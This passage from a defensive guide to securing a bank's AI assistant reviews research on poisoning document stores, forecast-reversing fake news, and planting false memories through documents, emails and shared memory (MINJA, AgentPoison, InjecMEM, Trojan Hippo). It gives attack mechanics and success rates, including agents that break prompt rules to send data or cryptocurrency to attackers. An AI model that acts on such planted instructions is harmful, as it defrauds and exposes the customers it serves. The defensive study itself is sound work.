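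A bank's assistant is in some ways easier to attack than the systems in the experiments. Banks publish their fees, so an attacker knows which answer to contradict and can guess how customers will phrase the question. A well-organized document store may also state each rule in only one or two places, leaving few genuine passages to compete with a planted one.

### False news and stock forecasts

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports the closest financial experiment, which concerns market news. The attacker has no access to the forecasting system and can only publish a news article that the system's archive will collect. Each article on stocks reports an invented event and contains no instructions, price figures or forecasts. The researchers tested these articles on 183 stock questions, using archives of real financial news from 2026.

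When the researchers put the fabricated article at the top of the model's context, it reversed 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. Some of that is noise, since 17% of such forecasts also reversed when the researchers reran the system without the article. The reversal rate ranged from 75% to 97% across the five models tested, all in use in 2026, so the older attack studies can't be dismissed just because their models are old. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for the fabricated one.

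Getting the article retrieved was harder. Four of the five single-forecast designs found it in 2% to 4% of runs, and one that also matched exact words found it in 15%. Two leading forecasting systems, which the researchers rebuilt from published descriptions, found it in about 90% because they run many searches with different wording. In Korn's test, by contrast, extra searching seemed to help defend against the attack, probably because CorruptRAG's text was almost always retrieved anyway and more searches could only add genuine evidence. An invented event has no genuine coverage to contradict it, so more searches mainly make the system more likely to find the fabrication.

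When the attacker published eight copies instead of one, the retrieval rate rose only from 21% to 28%. Publishing four articles that reported the event from different angles, such as earnings and the wider economy, raised it from 25% to 59%.

A bank that checked only its forecasts' average accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Accuracy was 48% without the planted article and 52% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. But the forecasts mostly followed the attacker's guesses, so accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way.

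These rates come from stock forecasts, so they do not transfer directly to the example bank's policy texts, which cover matters such as fees. They apply better to its research passages, which customers may consult before buying a fund. Accepting only well-known sources would not necessarily keep false news out. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake 2021 press release about Walmart, which went out over a commercial newswire and raised the price of the cryptocurrency litecoin by about 30%. In 2015 someone filed a false takeover offer for Avon in the US securities regulator's own system, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

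### Controlling what enters the store

The bank decides what goes into its document store, which gives it an advantage over a system that searches the open web. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts defences into layers and places provenance controls on the store ahead of any filtering of search results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strong checks on who updates the store would weaken their attack.

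At the example bank, approval could work as follows:

1. An employee submits a document. The software extracts all the text that the model would receive, including any that is invisible on the page.
2. A second employee, responsible for that subject, reads the extracted text and approves it.
3. The software splits the text into passages and signs each one with a cryptographic key that authors cannot use. The signature also covers the passage's provenance, including the name of the approver, and an expiry date.
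4. The search uses only passages with a valid signature that have not expired.

If an intruder later edits a passage directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and the search ignores the passage. The expiry date stops the search from using outdated price lists that no one remembered to remove. The stored provenance also helps staff trace a wrong answer to the passage behind it.

Signing proves that someone approved the text, but the text may still be false. For example, an analyst's research note that quotes a false press release can pass every step. The main drawbacks are staff time and delay. An urgent fee change needs a fast route through approval, which an attacker may try to exploit by claiming urgency. Reviewing all 50,000 existing passages would take months, so the bank should begin with those that state fees, limits, phone numbers or payment instructions, where a false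 sentence does the most harm.

Separate stores limit the damage when something false gets in. The bank can keep its approved policies in one store and its research and quoted news in another. Uploaded files stay out of both, and an authorization filter makes each file available only to the customer who uploaded it. When a customer asks about early withdrawal, the assistant then searches only the policy store. If the planted passage in the earlier example came from a research note, its score of 0.91 would not matter, because the search would never compare it with the product terms.

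The software now has to choose a store for each question. A wrong choice may produce no answer, or an answer from a less reliable store. Ordinary code or a small classifier should choose using only the customer's question, before the model reads any retrieved text. Otherwise, a planted passage could influence the choice. Some questions need more than one store. A customer who asks whether to withdraw a deposit early to buy a fund needs both the withdrawal rule and the research, and the app should show which store each part of the answer came from.

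### Comparing passages after the search

Other defences apply once a planted passage has already reached the search results. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose one called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers from each passage separately and the software combines the answers, so one planted passage can corrupt only one of those separate answers.

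For multiple-choice questions, the software can simply take a vote. Suppose it keeps $k$ passages and the attacker plants at most $k'$ of them. The planted passages can push out at most the $k'$ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top $k-k'$ genuine passages always remain. If $v_1$ of these vote for the leading answer and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the attacker cannot change the result as long as

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

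because the planted passages can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up. This holds whatever they contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

In the deposit example, suppose the software keeps four passages, one of them planted by the attacker. The other three are the product terms and the FAQ entry, which support the 90-day rule, and the help page, which gives no answer. The margin is 2, which exceeds 1, so the true rule is certain to win. If the software keeps only three passages, the FAQ entry may drop out, and the margin of 1 that remains is too small to guarantee that the true rule wins.

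To combine free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps the common ones and has the model write a final answer from those alone. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the questions, compared with none for the ordinary system. It cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. With ten passages, the keyword version needs eleven model calls instead of one.

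Such a guarantee is possible only if useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, which is a problem for a bank. To keep its store consistent, a bank should state each rule once, but voting works only if several passages state the same rule. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of 50 test questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, even in a store as large as Wikipedia's. A bank could add approved copies of each rule to strengthen the vote, but staff would then have to update every copy whenever the rule changed.

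Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, criticise RobustRAG for requiring too much computation and for needing most of the retrieved documents to be genuine. Their system compares documents from independent sources and learns over time which sources to trust. Like RobustRAG, it assumes that fewer than half the sources are hostile, but it also assumes that the hostile ones do not cooperate. It might suit market news from several suppliers, but it offers little protection for documents about the bank's own fees, because the bank is the only authority on them.

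*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which looks for planted passages by comparing the search results with one another. Texts written to push the same false answer tend to be very similar. The software groups the results by similarity, estimates how many are planted, and removes that many of the passages that appear most often among the closest pairs. It needs no extra model calls and ran 12.36 times faster than RobustRAG. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one, RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini model from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG reduced it only to 69%. This test puts RobustRAG at a disadvantage, because its guarantee excludes such cases by design.

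RAGDefender is better suited to attacks that add many similar texts to the store, because a single planted passage has no near-copies to help detect it. For simple questions, it also splits every set of results into two groups and treats one as suspect, so it would apparently drop at least one genuine passage even when there is no attack. In the deposit example, the product terms and the FAQ entry could easily be the most similar pair, and the filter might remove one of them and keep the planted text.

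Zhang and Stadie tested separation and filtering on their stock questions. For separation, they divided the archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each and took the median. This cut reversals from 82% to 14%, but four fabricated articles written from different angles raised them to 38%, because several parts then contained a fabricated article. For filtering, they had the model judge each passage by itself and discard any that looked fabricated. Reversals fell from 74% to 23%. The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages. A model cannot check events that happened after its training, so it has trouble distinguishing real news from invented news. It would probably have the same difficulty with a bank's private rules.

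The filter was also easy to avoid. When the researchers changed a single fact in a genuine article, the filter removed the article only 35% of the time. These altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, with or without the filter. Fully invented articles reversed a larger share when there was no defence, but a smaller share when the filter was used.

Using both defences together held reversals to 11% against four invented articles and 7% against four altered ones, about the 9% that occurs by chance. Sixteen altered copies raised the rate to 18%. Each forecast took 48 model calls, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. With no attack, 29% of decisions differed from those of the undefended system, compared with 9% between two runs of the undefended system. A bank might accept this for a research report prepared overnight. The number of model calls and the lost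 information are hard to justify when a customer is waiting in the app, particularly if approval already keeps most false documents out.

### Looking up rates and fees

The bank can store rates and fees in a table instead of relying on document search. For the early-withdrawal charge, the table can list the product, the charge and its effective date. When B asks about the charge, the model identifies the product and calls a tool, and ordinary code returns the current row. The search does not run, so a planted passage cannot enter the context. The same method works for transfer limits, exchange rates and the bank's phone numbers.

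If B's question also needs an explanation from the document store, the search has to run, and it might return a planted passage stating that the figure in the table is outdated. The app should therefore display the charge directly from the table, beside the model's text. The model's text may still give a different amount, so the software can compare any amounts in it with the table before showing the answer.

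The table needs an owner and the same approval process as the policy texts. Ideally the assistant reads the table that the bank uses to charge customers, since a separate copy will eventually fall out of date. The model can still choose the wrong product, so the app should name the product next to the charge. Many rules do not fit in a table. For example, whether a family can close a deposit early without charge after a death may depend on several conditions and on someone's judgement, so that answer still has to come from the approved policy texts or a member of staff.

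## Deciding what the assistant may remember about a customer

Staff can approve every passage in the example bank's document store, but they can't approve every note in the assistant's persistent memory, because the assistant saves notes about many customers every day and much of what it saves is private. Each note belongs to one customer, so a planted note harms fewer people than a false passage about fees, but it can mislead that customer repeatedly.

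When A asked the assistant to summarise a fraudster's letter, it saved a false account number for A's landlord from the letter to its memory. On 1 December, A starts a new conversation and types "pay my rent".

### Write, recall and use

The fraud has to get through three stages. The assistant must save the false account number (write). In December, the software must find that memory and put it in the context (recall). The model must then act on it by proposing a payment to the fraudster's account (use). The chance that all three happen is

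$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{recalled}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{recalled})$$

The write stage works differently depending on which model saves the memories. At the example bank, the model that talks to the customer also has a tool for saving memories. In another common design, that model has no such tool, and a separate memory manager, usually a smaller and cheaper model, reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. Mem0, a popular open-source memory system, works this way. If the manager gets only the customer's question and the assistant's answer, it never reads the letter. The fraudster then has to make the assistant repeat the false account number in its summary, in a form that the manager will save as a fact about A.

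Recall also varies. Some assistants put every saved memory into the context each time, while others use an embedding search or have another model choose. An attacker can prepare for an embedding search by rewording the false memory $m$ to bring it closer to the questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that the victim will probably ask, using the same similarity measure as in document search:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}(m,q_i)$$

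Of the rewordings that keep the intended meaning, the attacker chooses the one with the highest average. The attacker has to guess the questions to do this, but a tenant's request to pay the rent is easy to guess.

### How often models save planted memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three stages separately on six models. It used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents included news articles, legal filings, emails and earnings call transcripts. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was about actions an AI agent should take, such as uploading finished files to an outside address.

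An automated search produced the wording of the attack. One model proposed wordings, another reviewed why they had failed, and the first tried again. The resulting template works with any document and any false memory, so the attacker does not have to write a new attack for each victim. The wording matters a great deal. An earlier attack, which hid the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time against the GPT and Claude models. The new template had these write rates:

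| Model | Preferences and beliefs: model saves | Preferences and beliefs: separate manager | Agent actions: model saves | Agent actions: separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
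| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

A separate manager lowered every rate, though often not by much, and the size of the reduction depended on which model was the manager. When five different managers handled the same smaller sample of conversations, the average write rate ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager used for the figures in the table. The stricter managers often saved nothing in doubtful cases.

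The software around the model also has a large effect on the write rate. The researchers imitated each vendor's set-up, including the system prompt, the memory tool and the way it presents uploaded files. When they moved GPT-5.5 from the GPT-style set-up to the Claude-style one, its write rate fell from 97% to 3%. They changed all these parts at once, so the test doesn't show which of them helped. A bank builds most of these parts itself, so it should measure the write rate on its own system before trusting a figure for the model alone.

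When GPT-5.5 saved nothing, it nearly always answered the user's question without mentioning the planted text. Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% of such cases for preferences and beliefs, and in 61% for agent actions. An open refusal is more useful to a bank's customer, who then learns that someone has tampered with the document.

### Recall and use in later conversations

For the later stages, the researchers put false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations without the original document. A small model chose which memories to recall. When the new question was related to the false memory, the model recalled that memory 90% to 98% of the time. For unrelated questions, the rate was 3% to 8% for preferences and beliefs, and 13% to 18% for agent actions.

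An embedding search was much worse at leaving out irrelevant instructions. Even when it returned only five memories from a store of 40 to 60, it included the false agent-action memory for at least 98% of unrelated requests. The search had no minimum score, and planted instructions about finishing and sending files resemble most things people ask an agent to do.

Once a false memory was in the context of a related question, it influenced 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek) of conversations about preferences and beliefs. In tests of actions, the agent carried out or attempted the planted action in 60% (Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini) of cases. With unrelated questions, the rate never exceeded 17%. Pulipaka and colleagues think a related false memory works because it looks like useful background, such as a preference or a rule for the task. The model can follow it and still appear to be doing what the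 user asked.

False memories intended to steal data were among the hardest to plant. But once they were planted, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind, in 44% to 67% of runs depending on the model. In simulated work for a financial analyst, agents acted on a planted memory of some kind in 32 of 54 runs.

For each product, the researchers took 25 attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public website. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These results show that the laboratory set-up was realistic, but they are not success rates, because the sample left out every attack that had failed in the laboratory.

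### From three rates to one

The formula gives a rough estimate of the whole risk. For GPT-5.5, agent actions, a separate manager and a related later question, it is

$$0.465\times 0.96\times 0.79\approx 0.35$$

For Sonnet 4.6 under the same conditions, it is

$$0.055\times 0.94\times 0.60\approx 0.03$$

Almost all the difference between the two comes from the write stage. If GPT-5.5 saves its own memories, its write rate is 0.915 and the product rises to about 0.69.

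An appendix to the study tracks individual attacks through all three stages and reports that 65% succeed against GPT-5.5 and 3% against Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.5 figure is nearly twice the estimate of 35%, but it starts from a write rate of 79%, far above the 46.5% measured with a separate manager. In the appendix, the model seems to save memories itself, and a manager only chooses which ones to recall. If so, the 65% should be compared with the estimate of 69%, which is fairly close.

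Sonnet 4.6 saved three of 100 false memories, and the agent later acted on all three, which gives the 3%. In the separate test of the use stage, it acted on only 60%, but that test used a standard set of memories, many of which Sonnet would never have saved from a document. Three cases are too few to show whether the false memories that a model saves when it rejects most others are also the ones it is most likely to act on. If they are, multiplying the average rates of saving and use underestimates the risk.

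### Telling the model not to save

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save anything based on a document. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a short instruction to this effect and a longer one refined by an automated search. They also tried putting markers around the document to identify it as untrusted, both alone and with the short instruction. They tested each defence against the original attack and an adaptive one, which was developed by a search with access to the defence. The table gives write rates for false preferences and beliefs when the model does the saving, with the original attack first and the adaptive one second.

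| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 96.8% / 93.2% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 89.4% / 96.6% |
| Refined instruction | 0.0% / 2.6% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% |
| Markers | 69.6% / 84.0% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% |
| Markers and short instruction | 16.0% / 26.4% | 1.8% / 2.6% | 3.4% / 3.0% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

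Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved almost nothing under any of these defences, except that Sonnet's rates were 21.0% and 6.6% with the short instruction. For the other models, the refined instruction seemed to nearly solve the problem until the attacker adapted to it.

Some of the low success rates for adaptive attacks also depend on where the attacker put the text. In a further test of the markers on Kimi, the adaptive attack succeeded 3% of the time when the text was at the end of a document and 58% of the time when it was in the middle. A bank that tested only the end of the document would have concluded that the markers stopped nearly all of these attacks.

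The instructions interfered little with normal use. The models remembered what users directly asked them to remember in all but one of 840 tests. A bank should therefore include such an instruction, but not as its only protection.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested explicit security rules at the use stage on nine open-weight models. The planted document, disguised as a compliance memo citing a US securities rule, contained an instruction to copy outgoing emails to an outside "audit" address. The models were instructed in their prompt never to send email to an address that the user had not given in the current session, but seven of the nine did so anyway. A bank's assistant is supposed to follow compliance rules, so an attacker has good reason to disguise malicious instructions as one.

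### Planted product recommendations

Companies, as well as thieves, may plant memories, because a company can profit if assistants remember its product as the customer's preferred one. Microsoft's security researchers call this AI recommendation poisoning and described its rise in a February 2026 report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. Pulipaka and colleagues cite that report as evidence that the attack is practical. In their own tests, memories promoting a product were among the easiest to plant. These memories influenced 41.5% of later conversations on average, more than any other kind aimed at the user's preferences or beliefs.

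At the example bank, a fund company's brochure could lead the assistant to record that A prefers that company's funds. If A asked months later how to invest €5,000, the assistant could mention one of those funds first, and this would look like a personal touch. A would notice something wrong only by knowing that the recorded preference was false.

### A dormant instruction in an email assistant

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, studied a planted memory that stays inactive until the user raises certain subjects. They tested an assistant that reads and sends email for its user. The attacker sends one email, and when the assistant reads it during ordinary work, it saves a hidden instruction. When the user later talks about finance, tax, health, legal matters or identity documents, the assistant emails the attacker what the user has just written. In the finance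 examples, this includes the user's income, savings and debts.

The attacker never speaks to the assistant. Earlier attacks such as MINJA required the attacker to do so, so they are more relevant to memory that several customers share. Das and colleagues used an automated search to write a separate attack for each subject, memory design and defence, then tested each one on new conversations. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker.

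The study compared four memory designs: a list of notes that the model edits, Mem0, a search over past conversations, and keeping as much of the recent history as fits in the context. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design. Against GPT-5-mini, it succeeded between 15% of the time with the list of notes and 85% with Mem0. The success rate did not decline steadily as the number of sessions grew, so a planted instruction does not wear off with ordinary use. Results varied a lot with the order of the harmless sessions, though, so small differences between memory designs may not mean much.

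Das and colleagues then tried four defences, adapting the attack to each. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third column shows how well the assistant handled seven kinds of harmless task when its memory worked by searching past conversations.

| Defence | Attack success across memory designs | Average success on harmless tasks | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% | – |
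| Save only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 89% | Recalling what the assistant itself suggested earlier |
| Save nothing more in a session once the assistant has read the inbox | 0–5% | 71% | Recalling anything from such a session later |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% | Small losses on various tasks |
| Label memories and block sending | 0% | 71% | Replying to emails |

Against GPT-5-mini, all of these except the length limit cut attack success to zero. However, an average task score of 71% can mean that the assistant does five of the seven kinds of task perfectly and always fails at the other two, which is roughly what happened with two of the defences. Whether this matters depends on which tasks customers need.

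The length limit was the weakest defence. It was meant to separate the instruction from the subject that triggers it, but with the list of notes the attack succeeded as often as before, because an attacker can fit a complete instruction into 80 characters.

Saving only the user's messages should in theory have stopped every attack, since the hostile email could no longer enter memory. The remaining 5% to 10% may come from the inbox. Even without memory, Gemini sent the data to the attacker in 5% of runs, probably because it read the hostile email there again. Similarly, Leong found that removing the tool for recalling memories stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models, but some models in further tests found the planted document again and followed it directly. At the example bank, deleting the false account number may therefore not be enough while the landlord's letter is still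 among A's files.

### Why the labels work

The labelling defence is the only one of the four with a proof. It has these rules, which ordinary software enforces outside the model:

1. A session becomes untrusted when the assistant reads from an outside source, such as the inbox, or recalls a memory labelled untrusted.
2. It stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Every memory saved in an untrusted session gets the untrusted label.
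4. In an untrusted session, the software blocks every tool that can send data out.

The assistant saves a planted memory after reading the hostile email, so by rules 1, 2 and 3 the memory has the untrusted label. Recalling it in a later session makes that session untrusted by rule 1, and rule 4 allows messages to go out only from trusted sessions. A planted memory therefore can't cause a message to go out in a later session. This argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves or how cleverly the attacker writes.

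The protection depends on labels never getting lost. Mem0, for example, merges new facts with old ones, and a merged memory must take the untrusted label if any part of it had one. The rules also protect only against sending, so a recalled memory can still make the assistant give a false answer.

Rule 1 would be particularly difficult for banks. Strangers write payment references, so a question about spending would make the session untrusted and block payments until the session ended. Many customers check their balance and then pay a bill. The rules are workable only if the software keeps payment references out of the model's context, as it can for most spending questions.

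### What the example bank should allow

The bank's safest choice is to give the assistant no persistent memory. The assistant would still have the current conversation and could look up A's transactions, but A would have to repeat every month that rent should stay out of the total. This is a smaller loss for a bank's assistant than for a general one, because most of the customer information it needs is already in the bank's records.

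Fixed fields bring back most of the convenience. The bank decides in advance what the assistant may remember, such as the customer's language, whether to count rent as spending and how much the customer wants to save each month. Each field accepts only a choice from a list, a number or a date. A hostile letter could still change one of these settings, and A might get a wrong total, but no field can hold an instruction, a phone number or a reason to buy a particular fund. Fixed fields are therefore a much stronger limit than 80 characters of free text. Ordinary code can also apply most of the settings, so the model doesn't have to read them. The drawback is that the assistant can't remember anything the bank did not plan for. If A mentions saving for a sister's wedding, the assistant can keep the amount and the date but not the reason.

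If the bank wants free-text memories, it should save only what the customer has typed. The software that writes them should receive only the customer's messages, not documents, tool results or the assistant's own answers. Using a separate memory manager is not enough, because the managers that Pulipaka and colleagues tested still read the assistant's answers, and planted content reached them that way. For the list of notes, Das and colleagues considered it unsound to rely on saving only the customer's words, because a planted instruction could make the model call the save tool with the attacker's text. The bank would therefore also have to take the save tool away from the model that reads the documents.

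The rule has to cover where the content comes from, as well as who asked to save it. In Leong's tests, the user told the assistant to look up the compliance rules and remember them, and the hostile memo was among the results. A customer might also say "remember the account number in this letter". Under the rule, the assistant could save that sentence but not the number. The rule also means customers can't build on the assistant's earlier suggestions, such as a savings plan they worked out together last month. It still leaves a gap, because customers sometimes paste an email into the chat, and the software may not be able to tell it from their own typing.

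Provenance labels let the assistant save more, but they require restrictions later. Each memory would be labelled with the date, the session, whether it came from the customer or a document, and which outside text the model had already read. The bank could then let the assistant use a memory taken from a document to explain something, but block payments and messages for the rest of that session. The timing of these blocks would seem arbitrary to customers. The bank would also have to maintain the labels in all software that copies, merges or summarises memories.

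Expiry limits how long a planted memory can stay dormant. A customer who opens the app twice a week takes almost a year to reach 100 sessions, so a 90-day limit would remove many dormant instructions before they took effect. It would not stop an instruction that takes effect the next day, as the false rent account would. The period should run from the day the customer last confirmed the memory, because if each recall renewed it, a planted memory that was recalled often would never expire. The drawback is that customers have to confirm or repeat their preferences a few times a year.

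A memory page shows customers everything the assistant has saved about them, with its source and date, and lets them delete it. The app can also display a short notice in the chat whenever it saves something. The app's own code should write the notice, since a hijacked model might leave it out. The page adds no work for the customer, but the bank has to store memories as readable sentences instead of fragments of old conversations. Nobody knows how much protection the page gives. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test user review, deletion or the use of provenance when editing memories. Many customers will never open the page, and those who do will find a changed account number easier to spot than a false preference for a fund company, which looks much like a real one.

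The bank should never use memory to set a payee, an account number, a spending limit or a permission. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe almost the same fraud as the landlord's letter. An email tells an assistant that a colleague's address has changed, the assistant saves the new address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, their attacks got into memory about 98% of the time and took effect about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues propose a stricter policy for saving memories and a second check when the assistant recalls them, and report that these greatly reduce the attacks with little loss of usefulness.

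A bank's assistant has a simpler remedy than an email assistant, because the bank already keeps an official list of payees. When A types "pay my rent", the software should offer only accounts from that list. If the landlord really has changed banks, A has to edit the payee in the app, with the usual security checks, rather than just mention the change in the chat. This is slightly inconvenient, but it makes the false account number useless even if the attack has succeeded at both the write and recall stages. The same rule should apply to investments. The assistant can take A's attitude to risk from the form that A filled in for the bank, and ignore any memory that names a product. The advice will then be somewhat less personal and will leave out some real preferences that A has mentioned in passing.

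Fixed fields and a memory page would be enough for most customers. Free-text memory also needs the other controls, and each one removes some of its appeal. The bank could offer free-text memory later to customers who ask for it, after measuring the write rate on its own system with attacks adapted to its defences.

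## Deciding whether customers may share a memory

At the example bank, each saved memory belongs to one customer. The bank could also let the assistant learn from all customers' past cases. Suppose customer B disputes a hotel's charge on a credit card, and the assistant picks the wrong type of dispute twice before it finds the steps that work. The software saves B's question, the successful steps and the outcome as one record. When customer A has a similar problem a month later, the search finds B's record and the software puts it in the context as a worked example, so A gets the right steps straight away.

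There is some evidence that this kind of learning helps. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks whether each task succeeded, stores the verdict with the record, and uses it to decide which records to retrieve, merge or retire. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, agents with this memory succeeded 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points more often than agents with the best competing memory system. But both groups of agents had memory, so a bank can't tell from this result how much it would gain over having no shared memory.

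The search would retrieve a hostile customer's record just as it would retrieve B's. The model would treat the record as an example to follow, so it could affect everyone who asks something similar. Nobody at the bank would have read the record first, although they would read a new policy text.

### Attacks that need access to the database

*AgentPoison* (2024), an early attack, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory or document store. The attacker adds a few records and chooses a trigger, a string of words that causes any question containing it to retrieve those records. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records, with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. At a bank, the attacker would first have to break into a database, and would then still have to get the trigger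 into other customers' questions.

### Attacks through ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that has neither requirement. It needs only an ordinary user account and a memory that all users share.

The attacker chooses a victim term, such as a patient's number or a product name, and a target to replace it. The attacker wants to create a record in which a normal question about the victim term is followed by reasoning that answers for the target instead. A model would not produce this reasoning by itself, because nothing connects the two terms, so the attacker adds a bridging step. This is a false statement that links them, such as a claim that one patient's data is now stored under another's number.

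At first, the attacker adds this claim to the question as a fairly long explanation. The assistant repeats it in its reasoning, and the software saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again with a slightly shorter explanation. The search now returns the earlier exchange as an example, so the assistant fills in the missing part. After four or five rounds of shortening, the question alone produces the false reasoning. The final record is easy to retrieve because its question looks like anyone else's, and the false step appears only in the assistant's own words.

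The researchers tested this on a health-record agent with two hospital databases, a shopping agent, and a general question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the false reasoning, and the assistant later repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The last two columns below come from a smaller test with varying numbers of harmless questions from other users.

| Agent and data | What the attacker swaps | Attack success | With 25 harmless questions | With 100 harmless questions |
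|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | One patient for another | 57.0% | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Health records, eICU | One drug for another | 90.0% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Shopping, Webshop (GPT-4o) | One product for another | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| General questions, MMLU | The right answer for a wrong one | 68.9% | – | – |

These memories started almost empty, with four records for the health-record agent and none for the others. The main MIMIC-III test used 50 harmless questions and 15 attack questions, and the attacker asked each attack question in about five versions. If the software saved them all, the memory held around 75 records from the attacker and 54 others. A bank's shared memory would hold thousands of harmless cases, and no test used more than 100.

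Adding more harmless records clearly weakened the attack in only one of the three tests. Dong and colleagues suggest this happened because questions about different patients are short and similar, so harmless records compete with the planted ones. Bank customers' questions about their own accounts are also short and similar, which would help the bank. Questions about a particular product are probably closer to those in the drug and shopping tests, where 100 harmless questions made little difference.

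The attacker has to know the victim term but not the victim's exact question, since the researchers measured success on separate questions that contained the term. A particular bank customer is hard to target because customers never type their customer number, which the app takes from the login. A product name is a much better victim term, since the bank publishes it and many customers use it. A fraudster with an ordinary account could try to link the one-year deposit to a false phone number for early withdrawals.

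A bank gives every customer direct access to its agent, which is what an attacker needs to carry out MINJA. Torres and colleagues call the attack impractical because it requires this access, a fair objection for a personal email assistant that only its owner can talk to. If the bank's software saves a case whenever the customer marks the answer as helpful, a fraudster can also get a false answer saved by marking it as helpful.

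The MINJA experiments mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. In October 2026, Leong planted an instruction through a document and tested 29 newer and older models from three companies. Seven sent data to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4 sent no data to the attacker in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft email, but did so in all 20 runs when the user asked it to send one. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that ignores a planted record in one test will ignore it in the next.

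### One message, or a few false successes

An attacker with access to the model's weights may need only one message to poison the memory. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this message from two parts. The first contains many common words on a subject, such as health or finance, so that later questions on that subject retrieve the message. The second is a short string of tokens that makes the model give a fixed answer. An automated search finds this string by testing candidates in many invented contexts and at many positions, because the attacker can't know what other memories will surround the string.

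MemoryOS, a recent memory system, retrieved the planted message in at most 35.4% of cases, and the reported attack success rate reached 76.6%. That success rate apparently counts only cases in which the message was retrieved. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 27% for the whole attack. The strings also worked on larger and fine-tuned models from the same family, but rarely on other families unless the attacker had prepared for them. A bank that runs a well-known open-weight model is therefore more exposed than one that uses a closed model.

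In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant records that look like past successes. Each describes a common data-analysis task and recommends an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a check, with a label like "validated". Ten of the 110 records were planted, and these made up 23 of the 48 that the search returned for 12 ordinary requests. A random selection would have included about four.

This result is weaker evidence about banks than it seems. Srivastava and He counted the records the search retrieved, not what the agent then did with them, and they wrote the 12 requests themselves. The attack also needs an agent that runs code found in documents. In the experiment, this code built the whole store, including the 100 harmless records. A bank's assistant has no reason to run code from an upload, but a label such as "validated" could mislead the assistant just as easily if the label arrived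 by MINJA's route. The software should therefore never take a record's success label from the record's own text.

### A shared memory with access to money

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) examines ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS kept the history of all its users and platforms in one database and regularly put parts of that history into the model's context.

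The researchers first tried plain prompt injection. They gave an agent a wallet and an account on X, then posted a reply asking it to send them a small amount of cryptocurrency. The agent did so, first on a test network and then with real money. Marking text from X as untrusted data stopped this attack. But this defence failed if the wallet's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, because the shared history then contained a successful transfer and the new request looked like another one.

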